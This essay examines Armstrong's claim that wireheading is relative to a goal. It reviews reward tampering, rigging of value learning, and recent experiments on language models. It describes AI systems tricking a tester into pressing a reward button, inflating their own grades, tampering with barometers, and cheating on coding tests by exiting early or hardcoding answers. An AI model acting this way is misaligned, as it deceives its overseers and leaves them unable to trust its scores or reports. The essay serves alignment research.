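# Stuart Armstrong's "Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder"

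## The post and its example of the button

Stuart Armstrong's *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* (2019) is a one-page post on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems do what people want. Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, argues that a system wireheads only relative to a goal that someone wants it to achieve, so "wireheading" is not a natural category of behaviour.

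The argument concerns reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns to act so as to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number computed by a reward function. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues note in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) that writing a good reward function is hard, much like designing the scoring of a game. Designers usually start with a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the intended goal, and often find that the agent scores well on the proxy without doing what they intended. This pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who described it in a 1975 article on monetary policy. AI researchers use the term to mean that a proxy tends to stop tracking the intended goal when it is optimized hard.

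The wire in "wireheading" comes from the rat experiments that Olds and Milner published as *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). In *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, James Olds recalls pressing a button to send half a second of current into a rat's brain whenever it entered one corner of its enclosure, and the rat kept coming back. When rats could press a lever to stimulate themselves, some did so more than twice a second. Hungry rats chose the lever over food and would have starved if the experimenter had not stepped in. The science fiction writer Larry Niven coined "wirehead" in a 1969 novella. AI researchers now use "wireheading" to describe an agent getting a high reward by controlling how reward is measured or delivered, instead of achieving what its designers meant the reward to track.

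### The tester and the inspector

Armstrong asks the reader to imagine an AI, a human H and a button B. The researchers who built the AI have invited H to help test it by pressing B if the AI seems to be behaving well. The AI's reward depends only on that press, so the AI tricks H into pressing B. This looks like a clear case of wireheading, because the researchers wanted the press to record good behaviour and the AI got it without behaving well.

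In another version of the example, H is a meddlesome government inspector whom the researchers want to keep away from their work, and pressing the button will get rid of him. The AI runs the same software and uses the same trick, but this time it has done what its builders hoped for, and Armstrong calls the result efficiency. The difference is that the button press is now the researchers' goal, whereas with the tester it was only a proxy for their goal.

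In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. The AI has the same software and the same behaviour with the tester and with the inspector.
2. With the tester it is wireheading, and with the inspector it is not.
3. If software and behaviour settled the matter, the verdict would be the same both times.
4. So something else helps to settle it, and the relevant difference is what the researchers want the press to achieve.
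5. Therefore wireheading is relative to an intended goal.

Step 4 needs a small fix, because Armstrong changes H's job along with the researchers' wishes. If H were an inspector in both cases, and one group of researchers wanted an honest inspection while another wanted an empty building, the verdicts would still differ and only the wishes would have changed. Step 2 is easier to dispute, since it rests on how people are inclined to use a word. Someone could insist that the AI wireheads both times and that the researchers in the inspector story happen not to mind.

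Strictly speaking, the researchers' goal is to get the inspector to leave, and the button press is a means to that. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix the two, expressing people's ends together with their beliefs about how to reach them. If the inspector pressed the button and then stayed, the AI would get its full reward without achieving what the researchers wanted, and the trick would look like wireheading after all. Armstrong can accept this, because whether the trick counts as wireheading still depends on the goal.

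Once somebody has named the goal, whether the AI achieved it or merely secured the button press is a question of fact. The conclusion is therefore narrower than the post's title might suggest, since "in the eye of the beholder" usually means that there is no point in arguing, and the example doesn't support that. For researchers who want an honest test, the trick is harmful whether or not they call it wireheading. Two people can also judge the same event differently and both be right, if they have different goals in mind. The government that sent the inspector presumably wanted an inspection, so the AI did wirehead relative to the government's goal.

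### The comments under the post

Gordon Seidoh Worley commented under the post that whether a system suffers from a Goodhart failure is also in the eye of the beholder. This seems right, for a reason the button example already illustrates, which is that a proxy can diverge from a goal only if there is a goal. Another commenter, Dagon, treated "wirehead" as little more than shorthand for Goodhart's law.

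Worley then gave the example of heroin addicts, who often know that the drug makes them feel good at the expense of other things and choose it because they want to feel good. Worley wrote that this feels to the addict like getting what they want, and that only an observer who has judged the addict's values to be wrong would see it as wireheading. Armstrong mostly agreed but pointed out that addicts can at other times prefer not to have heroin. He added that he was addicted to lesser things, such as the news, and had done some things even though he knew before, during and after that he did not want to do them.

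That reply is short but important. It does not dispute that wireheading is relative to a beholder, but it points out that the beholder may be the addict, since the goal that the drug defeats may be the addict's own. It also separates what a person does from what the person wants, as Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had done with a proof that behaviour alone does not reveal preferences. Worley went on to make a broader claim, that wireheading exists only as long as one believes one's values rest on something true. The button example does not support this claim, because the AI can serve or fail the researchers' wish to be rid of an inspector whether or not that wish has a foundation in moral truth.

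The most direct challenge came from a commenter named avturchin, who proposed to define wireheading by its mechanism. An agent wireheads, he suggested, when it modifies itself to reach its own reward function and sets it to the maximum, so that nothing in the outside world affects it any more. If this definition worked, one could recognise wireheading by inspecting the machine. Armstrong was willing to treat such behaviour as a special case of Goodhart's law, but answered that the definition also has to assume that nobody wants the reward function to be at its maximum. An AI's reward function is part of the world, and somebody could want it in that state. avturchin replied that this was what he had meant.

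A defender of the mechanical definition could have rejected the assumption and stipulated that self-modification of this kind is wireheading, wanted or not. But the word would then no longer mark a failure, and the definition would exclude the AI that tricks its tester, which leaves its own reward function untouched. Dagon similarly objected that avturchin had described a fine example of wireheading, and that Niven's original wireheads had not modified their reward functions either. Armstrong later tried to give a sharper definition in *Defining AI wireheading*, but still treated wireheading as relative. The AI researcher Tom Everitt asked whether the point resembles the way that calling something an agent depends on the observer's stance, and Armstrong said that to some extent it does.

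### Whether safety methods can do without values

Armstrong ends the post with a broader claim, which he presents as a feeling. He suspects that failures like wireheading in value learning, low-impact design and corrigibility also depend on at least a partial specification of what people value. If so, none of these methods is fully value-agnostic, meaning able to work without any information about human values. The post doesn't argue for this claim, so his case for it has to come from his other writing.

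A low-impact AI carries out its task while changing the rest of the world as little as possible. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give such an AI the utility function U = u − μR, where u scores the task, R is a penalty that grows with the AI's effect on the world, and μ sets the weight of the penalty. To measure the effect, they compare the world in which the AI turns on with the world in which a chance fault keeps it off. In one version, the designers choose millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and R is the largest difference that the AI makes to the probability of any combination of their values. Because every action shifts atoms everywhere, Armstrong and Levinstein aim for "no important impact". Which impacts are important depends on what people care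 about, even though the method looks value-agnostic because none of the variables refers to human welfare.

*Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*, which Armstrong had posted by early March 2019, makes this argument with an imagined AI that has four outputs. Three turn on coloured lights. The fourth either starts a nuclear war or turns on a yellow light, and the AI's builders can never remember which. If it starts a war, nobody would call the AI low-impact. But suppose a utility function gives +100 when no yellow light shines in the room during a particular hour, and an astronomically large negative score when one does. Under that function, war is the low-impact option and the yellow light is the catastrophe. Armstrong calls the function silly, but a definition of low impact that treats all utility functions alike cannot exclude it. He also gives the example of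 a robot that must avoid irreversible changes. Breaking a vase is irreversible, but so is disturbing the convection currents in the room, and only human preferences explain why the vase matters more.

The second half of that post's title softens the claim. People who disagree deeply about morality agree about the vases, so a designer can specify enough to get low impact without specifying all human values.

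One commenter was not persuaded by the yellow-light example. He or she argued that engineers routinely get decent results in areas where a theorem rules out a method that works for every conceivable case, and that a capable AI would probably not treat the yellow-light function as reasonable. Armstrong answered that saying which functions are reasonable is what he was asking for. Their positions are closer than the exchange suggests, because an AI that learns from its training which functions people find reasonable has acquired information about values, even though no designer wrote it down. They still disagree about how hard that step is. Armstrong's evidence is mainly his own failed attempts, and he grants that others have different intuitions.

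An AI system is corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite the default incentives for rational agents to resist shutdown or changes to their preferences. *New paper* (2014), in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced a paper that Armstrong co-wrote, quotes this definition. Whether a system is corrigible therefore depends partly on its creators' opinion.

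Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, had asked how far corrigibility can go without a theory of human values. His example is a valet serving an ageing billionaire, who wants to see the family albums before he divides his money among his grandnephews. A valet who puts flattering pictures of one nephew on top is manipulating him, unlike one who picks a fair sample. The billionaire then decides to leave the money to a good charity instead, but he has only vague ideas of what makes a charity good, so he asks the valet to teach him. The valet could steer him towards low administrative costs, animal welfare, or causes close to home, and any of these would fit his half-formed values. A list of forbidden tricks is little help, because a persuasive enough AI could lead him to the same view in one pleasant conversation. Armstrong concluded that one has to judge corrigibility by its outcome,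 against some idealised version of what the person should have come to value, and that this is most of the work of establishing human values.

Paul Christiano, whose use of corrigibility Armstrong was criticising, replied that one can look at what the AI is trying to do. A user can ask the AI what it wants to achieve in a conversation and then probe the answer. To pass this test while still manipulating the user, the AI would need an elaborate set of lies. Armstrong objected that true answers can also mislead, and that the test is of little use when the AI has to work out the user's preferences, as with the charities. Christiano's proposal requires far less than a full theory of human values, which counts against the strong conclusion of 2018. It is broadly consistent with the weaker claim of 2019, since the test still depends on the user to say which kinds of influence are unwelcome.

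### Rigging and influence

Value learning, in which an AI learns from people what it should pursue, is the hardest case for the claim, and the difficulty comes from Armstrong's own work. In *Rigging is a form of wireheading* he describes a bot that guards the secret parts of an internet forum. It earns reward for admitting users who have the right to enter, which it checks by asking for a password. This works as long as the bot can only send that one request. Once it can send any message, its best plan is to tell every user the password and let them all in, so the fact it was supposed to learn now depends on its own actions.

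Armstrong, Leike and colleagues turned the problem into two formal conditions. In their model an agent acts and observes until it has a complete history, and a learning process assigns a probability to each reward function R on the basis of that history. The process is uninfluenceable if one can assign probabilities to reward functions given the environment alone, so that for every R and every complete history

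P(R | history) = Σ P(R | environment) × P(environment | history),

where the sum runs over the possible environments. The agent then learns its reward function as it would learn any other fact, by finding out what sort of world it is in. Unriggability is weaker. It requires only that the reward function the agent can expect to end up with, averaged over the possible histories, is the same whatever policy the agent follows (a policy being the rule that says what it does in each situation).

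The running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. Banking is the easier reward to earn, worth 10 compared with 1 for medicine.

| What the child believes about the answers | Learning process |
|---|---|
| The parents agree; both answers equally likely | Uninfluenceable: asking either parent reveals a fact |
| All four combinations of answers equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable |
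| The mother will say banker, the father doctor | Riggable: the child picks a career by picking a parent |

With all four combinations of answers equally likely, the choice of which parent to ask does not change the odds of either career. But suppose the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor. If each parent's answer would make the career they name certain, then banking and medicine must both be the right reward in that world. They cannot both be right, so no fact about the world determines which reward is right.

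An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, the agent is rewarded for winning, and it can swap the two reward functions before the toss. Each reward function still has a probability of one half after the swap, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will still make the swap, because it will then be rewarded for losing, and losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

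Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid containing the two parents, a pile of money and a stethoscope. When both parents would have said "doctor", the ordinary agent learned to ask neither. Its learning process left the career undecided, and it walked to the money, scoring 4.9 by that process and −0.1 by the doctor's reward. An agent with an uninfluenceable learning process went straight to the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

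Neither condition specifies which reward function is right, so a designer could check both without any opinion on banking and medicine. One safety property of value learning can therefore be stated in value-agnostic terms. If "work" means only that the agent does not steer its own learning, Armstrong's closing claim is too strong.

A learning process can meet the conditions and still learn the wrong values. One that settles on banking after every possible history is uninfluenceable, but it is useless to a child who ought to be a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues show more generally that a suitable relabelling of the reward functions leaves an unriggable process unriggable. For example, the process stays unriggable if the two careers are swapped, so that a child who hears "banker" sets out to become a doctor.

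The same gap appears in their remedy, which uses a counterfactual to make any learning process uninfluenceable. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now will write the reward itself, but one told to maximise what someone would have written if the agent had never been switched on gains nothing by writing its own. For the grid, the researchers fixed a default route that leads to the mother, so the correct reward was whatever she would say. A default route to the father would have made the learning process just as uninfluenceable, but it would have given the opposite career wherever the parents disagree.

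Armstrong had made the same point about an earlier design, the agent in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), which neither seeks nor resists approved changes to its values. He called it a partial solution and said the "much bigger" part was making the agent converge on values that are friendly to humans. The 2020 paper adds that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want the guarantee therefore have to decide whose answers count, and what counts as asking, before they switch the agent on.

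## The barometers and the search for a definition of wireheading

In the button example, wireheading is relative to a goal, but so is every other way of failing at a task. In *Defining AI wireheading*, Armstrong tries to say what sets wireheading apart. He imagines an AI that controls the weather and earns reward for raising air pressure, and goes through the ways it might collect that reward.

The AI could rewrite the counter that stores its reward, or interfere with the wire that feeds the counter. It could threaten the people who decide what goes on the wire. It could take over all the world's barometers and set them to record high pressure, or build a small dome around each one and pump in extra air. Armstrong calls all of these clear cases of wireheading. He is less sure about an AI that fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, because this does raise the pressure. The AI has failed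 its designers, since nobody wanted the pressure raised this way, but Armstrong does not think it has wireheaded.

### Narrow measurement channels

Armstrong's definition requires an implicit goal and a narrow measurement channel that people intend as a measure of that goal. "Narrow" means that the channel is much smaller than the thing it measures. An agent wireheads if it manipulates the channel instead of moving towards the goal, and the channel no longer measures the goal.

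A barometer under a dome correctly measures the pressure of the air around it, but the AI has cut that air off from the rest of the atmosphere. Armstrong therefore counts a barometer's immediate surroundings as part of the measurement channel. Those surroundings are tiny compared with the atmosphere, so the domes qualify as wireheading. Raising the pressure with carbon dioxide does not, because the AI is then working on the same scale as its goal. This distinction depends heavily on the word "narrow". If people wanted higher pressure for the sake of better weather, then pressure is itself a proxy, and the AI has raised it without improving anyone's weather. This case avoids being wireheading only because the atmosphere is so large.

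Armstrong wanted a definition between two existing kinds. One kind, which he had used himself, starts from a causal diagram and says that an agent wireheads if it changes a particular measured value without changing the thing measured. He thinks this is correct but covers only the channel someone thought to include in the diagram. The other kind counts any exploitation of a gap between an agent's true goal and a substitute for it as wireheading, which includes nearly everything under Goodhart's law. Armstrong's counterexample is a school that teaches to the test. Its pupils' results may stop reflecting their education, but teachers would use drilling and memorisation anyway, and except in extreme cases the school has not seized control of a narrow channel.

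The domes also show that the definition is vague. A single dome around the whole planet, with extra air inside, would not be wireheading. But the small domes could gradually grow and merge into that single dome, with no exact point at which the wireheading stopped. Armstrong accepts that borderline cases must exist. One commenter replied that no reasonably simple goal would lead an AI to build domes between small and planet-sized. That may well be true, and it would make borderline cases rare, but a prediction about what AIs are likely to do doesn't make the word less vague.

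Armstrong's other hard case is a real one from CoastRunners, a computer game about boat racing. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions*, most people take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other players, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. Armstrong thinks this is probably not wireheading, because the game offers little to do besides steering and hitting targets, so the agent was doing roughly what its designers expected, in an odd way. He adds that the same behaviour in a corner of SimCity would look more like wireheading, because the score there is supposed to reflect a whole city's population, taxes and amenities.

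Others agree about the boat, but for different reasons. Google DeepMind (2020) attributes its behaviour to a badly chosen reward. The points for hitting targets were meant to help the agent learn, but they changed which behaviour was best. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, class it as specification gaming, or exploiting flaws in a reward function's design.

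Armstrong's definition depends on the observer in two ways. First, the observer supplies the goal. If two AIs are competing for the highest score and nobody cares how they get it, the circling boat is simply playing well. Second, the observer judges what counts as narrow, so people who want the same thing from the weather could disagree about a dome over Belgium. The second dependence is much less serious. It is like disagreeing about whether a man is bald, and both people would still want the AI to stop building domes.

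### Gaming and tampering

Everitt, who also commented under this post, had moved away from the word "wireheading". His broadest category was reward hacking, in which the reward an agent observes differs from its true performance. He divided this into reward gaming, where the agent exploits a mistake in the process that computes the reward, and reward tampering, where the agent modifies that process. He suggested that Armstrong's wireheading amounts to tampering with the measurement of the goal.

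If one applies this division to Armstrong's cases, the line falls in the same place:

| What the agent does | Armstrong's verdict | In Everitt's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites the reward counter or alters its wire | Wireheading | Tampering with the reward |
| Threatens the people who set the reward | Wireheading | Tampering with the users' feedback |
| Resets the barometers or puts small domes over them | Wireheading | Tampering with observations |
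| Fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide | Not wireheading | Gaming |
| Circles the lagoon in CoastRunners | Probably not wireheading | Gaming |

Everitt's definition is attractive because it might let us tell whether an agent is wireheading by examining how the system works. The definition does refer to the intended goal, through the words "true performance", but whether an agent modified a process seems like something an engineer could determine.

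The fuller treatment by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the hope is only partly justified. Their main example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at any moment is

reward = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area),

where a and b are each either +1 or −1. The designers want diamonds, so a should be +1 and b should be −1, but the agent starts with the values the wrong way round. If it walks past the user, the user corrects them. The grid also has two special tiles, and stepping on one flips a or b. An ordinary reward-maximising agent sets both to +1 and collects everything.

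Both the user and the tiles change the reward function, but only the tiles count as tampering. Everitt and colleagues define tampering as influencing the reward function by breaking one of the conditions under which the designers expect it to come out right. Here, the conditions are that the agent does not dodge the user and does not visit the tiles. If the agent steps once on each tile, it flips both values and gets exactly the reward function its designers wanted, but by this definition it has still tampered. The definition therefore depends on which ways of changing the reward function the designers approved, not on whether the result is what they intended. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the standard mathematical description of an agent and its environment is not enough to identify such tampering.

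Intentions also matter when the agent tampers with what the reward function observes. A robot can turn its head to change what its camera shows, but taping a picture over the lens is cheating, even though the camera still correctly shows what is in front of it. Everitt and colleagues therefore ask whether the agent has changed the relation between the observation and the features that matter for the task, beyond an "intended range of variation". The domes fit this description well, but only because somebody has said that the atmosphere is what matters. The paper also describes tampering with observations as a form of gaming, since it fools a reward function that the agent has left intact, and this blurs the clean division in Everitt's comment.

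Majha and colleagues rely more heavily on structure. Their diagrams have separate nodes for the state of the world, the agent's observations, its reward and its beliefs. By their definition, an agent wireheads if it acts on any node other than the state. They concede that this may count an agent that repairs its designers' mistakes as wireheading. They also say it is difficult to choose where the state ends and the observation begins. In the barometer example, the air under a dome could be part of the weather or part of the instrument. Someone has to decide which before drawing the diagram, and the natural way to decide is to ask what the barometers are for.

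Structure is more useful for prevention. At time k, an ordinary agent plans to maximise the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over future times t, where Sₜ is the state of the world and Θₜ is the reward function in force at time t. It can raise this sum by rewriting later reward functions. Everitt and colleagues analyse an agent that instead maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ). This agent evaluates the whole future with its present reward function, so it gains nothing by rewriting later ones. It may still have an incentive to protect its present reward function, and in the grid it would avoid the user and go on collecting rocks. The designers can remove that incentive by making the agent plan as if it will keep its present reward function whatever happens. It then has no reason to avoid the user, who corrects its reward function, and it collects diamonds.

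One condition of the guarantee is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. But, as with the conditions against rigging, a designer could build in this safeguard without knowing whether the agent should collect rocks or diamonds. Everitt and colleagues note that it leaves open how to write a good reward function.

Rohin Shah, who summarised Armstrong's post for an AI alignment newsletter, doubted that wireheading deserves its own category. He saw it as a fuzzy subset of specification gaming and said he would be surprised by a solution to all of wireheading that did not also solve specification gaming. He made an exception for kinds of wireheading with clear distinguishing features, such as reward tampering, but did not expect these to be the main source of risk from AI.

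The dome example supports Armstrong because an agent can build the domes without ever touching its reward function. One remedy that Everitt and colleagues consider is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world, since an AI that has just built a dome knows that the atmosphere outside is unchanged. But this works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs and determine whether the task is complete, so the designers still have to specify the task.

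### A model that grades its own work

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, take the opposite view from Shah. They regard wireheading as a subset of reward hacking that needs its own remedy. Most reward hacking calls for a better reward, but wireheading calls for a system in which the agent cannot control its reward signal. Their experiment, in which a language model does a task and then grades itself, is a convenient test for the competing definitions because the manipulation is so simple.

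They first prove a small result about when manipulating the measurement is better than doing the task. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. One action, available in every state, manipulates the measurement and always earns an expected reward of 1, while actions that go through the task earn at most r, which is less than 1. The manipulative action is then better than any task action by at least 1 − r.

Suppose that r is 0.2 and that each step's reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Manipulating forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10. Doing the task once and manipulating from then on is worth at most 0.2 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.2. The difference is at least 0.8, whatever the discount. This argument relies only on the two bounds and the fact that manipulation is always available, so it doesn't depend on the intended reward.

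For the experiment, Africa and Ting trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds. They compared three conditions:

- **Control:** the model does the task, and an external score sets its reward.
- **Honest:** the model also grades itself, but the external score still sets its reward.
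- **Selfgrade:** the model's own grade is its reward.

On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the Control condition both were around 0.20. Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and about 0.55 in the Honest condition, where inflating the grade earned nothing. So more than half of the inflation occurred without the incentive, and control over the reward can explain the remaining 0.37 or so. Inflation was much lower for film reviews, at about 0.20. On arithmetic, Mistral learned to reach an accuracy of 0.75 while still inflating its grades.

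One can establish some of this from the code, such as that the grade sets the reward in one condition and not in the others. Africa and Ting's formal definition is structural in the same way, since it requires a wireheading action to change the observation directly, and not only by changing the state of the world. But calling a grade inflated requires comparing it with the quality of the work, and they judge that quality by the designers' standard, which they call the intended reward. A researcher who wanted a model that always gives itself full marks, perhaps to test a program for detecting inflated grades, could run the same training and be pleased with the result.

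Even the standard is a proxy. Africa and Ting scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much a text overlaps with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can score low. Some of the 0.55 in the Honest condition may therefore reflect ROUGE's strictness rather than the model's overconfidence.

The structural definitions also disagree about this case. Africa and Ting's definition counts it as wireheading, since the model sets the observation on which its reward depends. In Everitt's terms it looks more like gaming, because the designers made the grade the reward and the model used that process exactly as they built it. One could still call it tampering by saying that the grade was supposed to track the quality of the summary, but that is a claim about what the designers intended.

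Taking the grade out of the reward removed the incentive to inflate the grade, and nobody had to improve the definition of a good summary. This supports Africa and Ting's view. But the change also left the reward dependent on an overlap score, which a model could learn to game, so Shah's problem remains.

### Permitted and forbidden hacks

In all these cases, the designers' intentions affect how an observer classifies what the AI did. Recent work on language models suggests that these intentions can also affect what an AI learns, if someone tells the AI about them.

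Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, describe a study that Anthropic published in November 2025. Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training became misaligned much more widely, for instance reasoning about harmful goals and cooperating with malicious users. When the training instructions presented the cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but did not develop the wider misalignment. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting.

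Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which a model could pass by exiting before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into its code. They averaged ten measures of misalignment, including whether the model would frame a colleague for breaking the law. Models that learned to cheat without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36, depending on the run. Models that learned to cheat with permission scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

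This resembles the story of the tester and the inspector, but in that story the AI stayed the same. Here the developers put their wishes into the prompt, which changes the model's input, so training can produce a different model. If a developer privately decided not to mind the cheating, it would count as success rather than wireheading by Armstrong's definition, but training would still produce the misaligned model. The experiment therefore cannot confirm a definition of wireheading. It does give a practical reason to care about the relation Armstrong picked out, because whether a hack goes against the developers' stated wishes may help predict what else the model will do.

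How far it predicts this is in dispute. Jose and Stastny also trained models on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented such cheating as compatible with good behaviour. These models spoke well of cheating, even under hostile questioning, but after learning to cheat they scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than the models that had received no permission. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, compared six prompts on a smaller model, ranging from forbidding the hack to requesting it, and found no clear benefit from permission. They agreed with a commenter that the comparison was hard to interpret because misalignment was rare in most of their tests and the error bars were wide.

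Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, tried the reverse. Their models had learned to cheat without becoming broadly misaligned, so partway through training they added prompts that strongly condemned cheating. The models cheated less for a while and then went back to it, and their scores on the misalignment tests hardly changed. This suggests that breaking an explicit prohibition is not enough to make a model broadly misaligned.

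The closest match to Armstrong's pair of cases comes from *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), which used two existing training datasets with identical answers, all of them insecure code. In one dataset, the users had not asked for insecure code, and models trained on it became broadly misaligned. In the other, the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. GPT-4.1 trained on the second dataset showed almost no misalignment on ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions were worded to resemble the training requests. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%.

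One explanation is that a model ties what it learns to the prompt used in training, regardless of what the prompt means. Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that training with even arbitrary fixed prompts can stop a trait from appearing when the prompts are absent. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models cheated nearly all the time with a training instruction and almost never after the researchers removed it. The prompt's meaning can matter very little. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model to answer as Hitler would, under an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, and an instruction never to do so could also make it answer as Hitler.

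A prompt's meaning does seem to matter, though. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, strong inoculation prompts cut misalignment in three models from about 7% to between 0.2% and 0.3%, and prompts that asked for the bad behaviour worked better than placebo prompts.

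## Why behaviour does not show what a person wants

If wireheading is relative to a goal, an observer has to know the goal before deciding whether anyone has wireheaded. The researchers with the button could say what they wanted from it, but a person who keeps pressing a pleasure lever may never have said what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that watching what the person does is not enough to find out, however long the observer watches.

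Inverse reinforcement learning programs observe behaviour and infer the reward function behind it. They usually assume that people act optimally, or optimally apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann asked what a program could infer if it knew nothing about how rational the person was.

### Planners and reward functions

In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, a person has a reward function R, which gives each state and action a number between −1 and 1, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The person's policy is π = p(R). The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. The observer sees only π. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that it knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up.

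The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, take the planner that ignores its input and always returns π. This planner returns π for every reward function, so the policy doesn't rule out any of them. The proof is this short because the model doesn't require a planner to plan well.

One example, which is not Armstrong's own, is a person who presses a pleasure lever every day and can only press or refrain. The paper's general constructions apply directly to this case and give three "degenerate" ways to split the person's policy into a planner and a reward function. Regret is the reward the best policy would have earned minus the reward the person actually gets.

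| Planner | Reward for pressing | Reward for refraining | Regret per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: presses whatever the reward function | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | 0 − (−1) = 1 |

A footnote in the paper gives the regret of the anti-greedy pair as −1 at each step, but −1 is the reward the person receives. The regret should be 1, because regret cannot be negative under the paper's definition.

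On the greedy reading, the person succeeds every time they press the lever. On the anti-greedy reading, they want to refrain and fail every day, accumulating a regret of 30 after a month. On the indifferent reading, they want nothing, so pressing can't succeed or fail. Whether the person has wireheaded also depends on what they want. If they want the stimulation for its own sake, the lever gives them what they want. If pleasure normally tracks something else they want, and the lever supplies the pleasure without it, they have wireheaded by their own standard.

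Nobody is anti-greedy in general, but a more believable pair of planner and reward function gives the same result. Worley's heroin addict might have a reward function that favours refraining and a planner that works well except when the drug is within reach, and he would still use heroin every day.

Asking the person what they want, or offering them a padlock for the lever, is a good test in ordinary life, but it doesn't settle the question here because what they would say and do is already part of the policy. If the person locks the lever away when they can and presses it when they can't, a greedy planner with a reward of 1 for each of those actions fits perfectly. These are strange things to want, but we know that only because we already know a lot about people.

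Armstrong had made the same point informally in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*. His example is an agent H that presses one button until an outside observer presses a button marked X, and then switches to another. One could say that H wants to press its original button and X makes it press the wrong one, or that H wants to press whichever button X selects.

The ambiguity matters most if an AI has to act for the person. Write Reg(π, R) for the regret of a policy π under a reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a bound that Everitt and others had proved for agents with a corrupted reward signal: whatever policy π the AI follows,

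max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × (max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)).

In the lever example, the AI's regret is highest, at 2 a day, when the right action is worth 1 and the AI takes one worth −1. An AI that always presses for the person risks the full 2. If it tosses a coin instead, its expected regret is at most 1, half the maximum, and no other rule guarantees less.

Even for rational agents, behaviour does not determine the reward function. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences, Rawat and Rust (2026) point out that an observer can always set the reward for an action to the logarithm of its probability. For someone who presses on 90% of days, this gives about −0.11 for pressing and −2.30 for refraining. In the standard model of choice, these numbers reproduce the behaviour exactly, but they only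 restate it. This ambiguity is easier to reduce than the one Armstrong and Mindermann describe. An observer who can assume the agent is rational can determine the rewards up to a constant by watching it in two sufficiently different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the person would do in every environment and still cannot separate the planner from the reward function.

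### Why simplicity does not help

Results like this often matter less if the observer prefers simple explanations. A planner that always does the worst thing sounds contrived, so one might expect Occam's razor to rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object.

If a pair (p, R) fits the policy, applying p to R gives the policy. A short addition therefore turns a program for any such pair, including the sensible one, into a program for the policy. Another short addition turns that into a program for any of the degenerate pairs. The greedy pair, for example, needs only the instruction "give 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else". So the program for each degenerate pair is at most slightly longer than the program for the simplest pair that fits.

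Reversing the preferences in an account of someone's behaviour adds even less to its length. Let −p denote the planner that flips the sign of its input before planning, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. So for every believable account of the lever presser, there is another that is nearly as short and predicts the same behaviour in every situation, but in which the person wants exactly the opposite.

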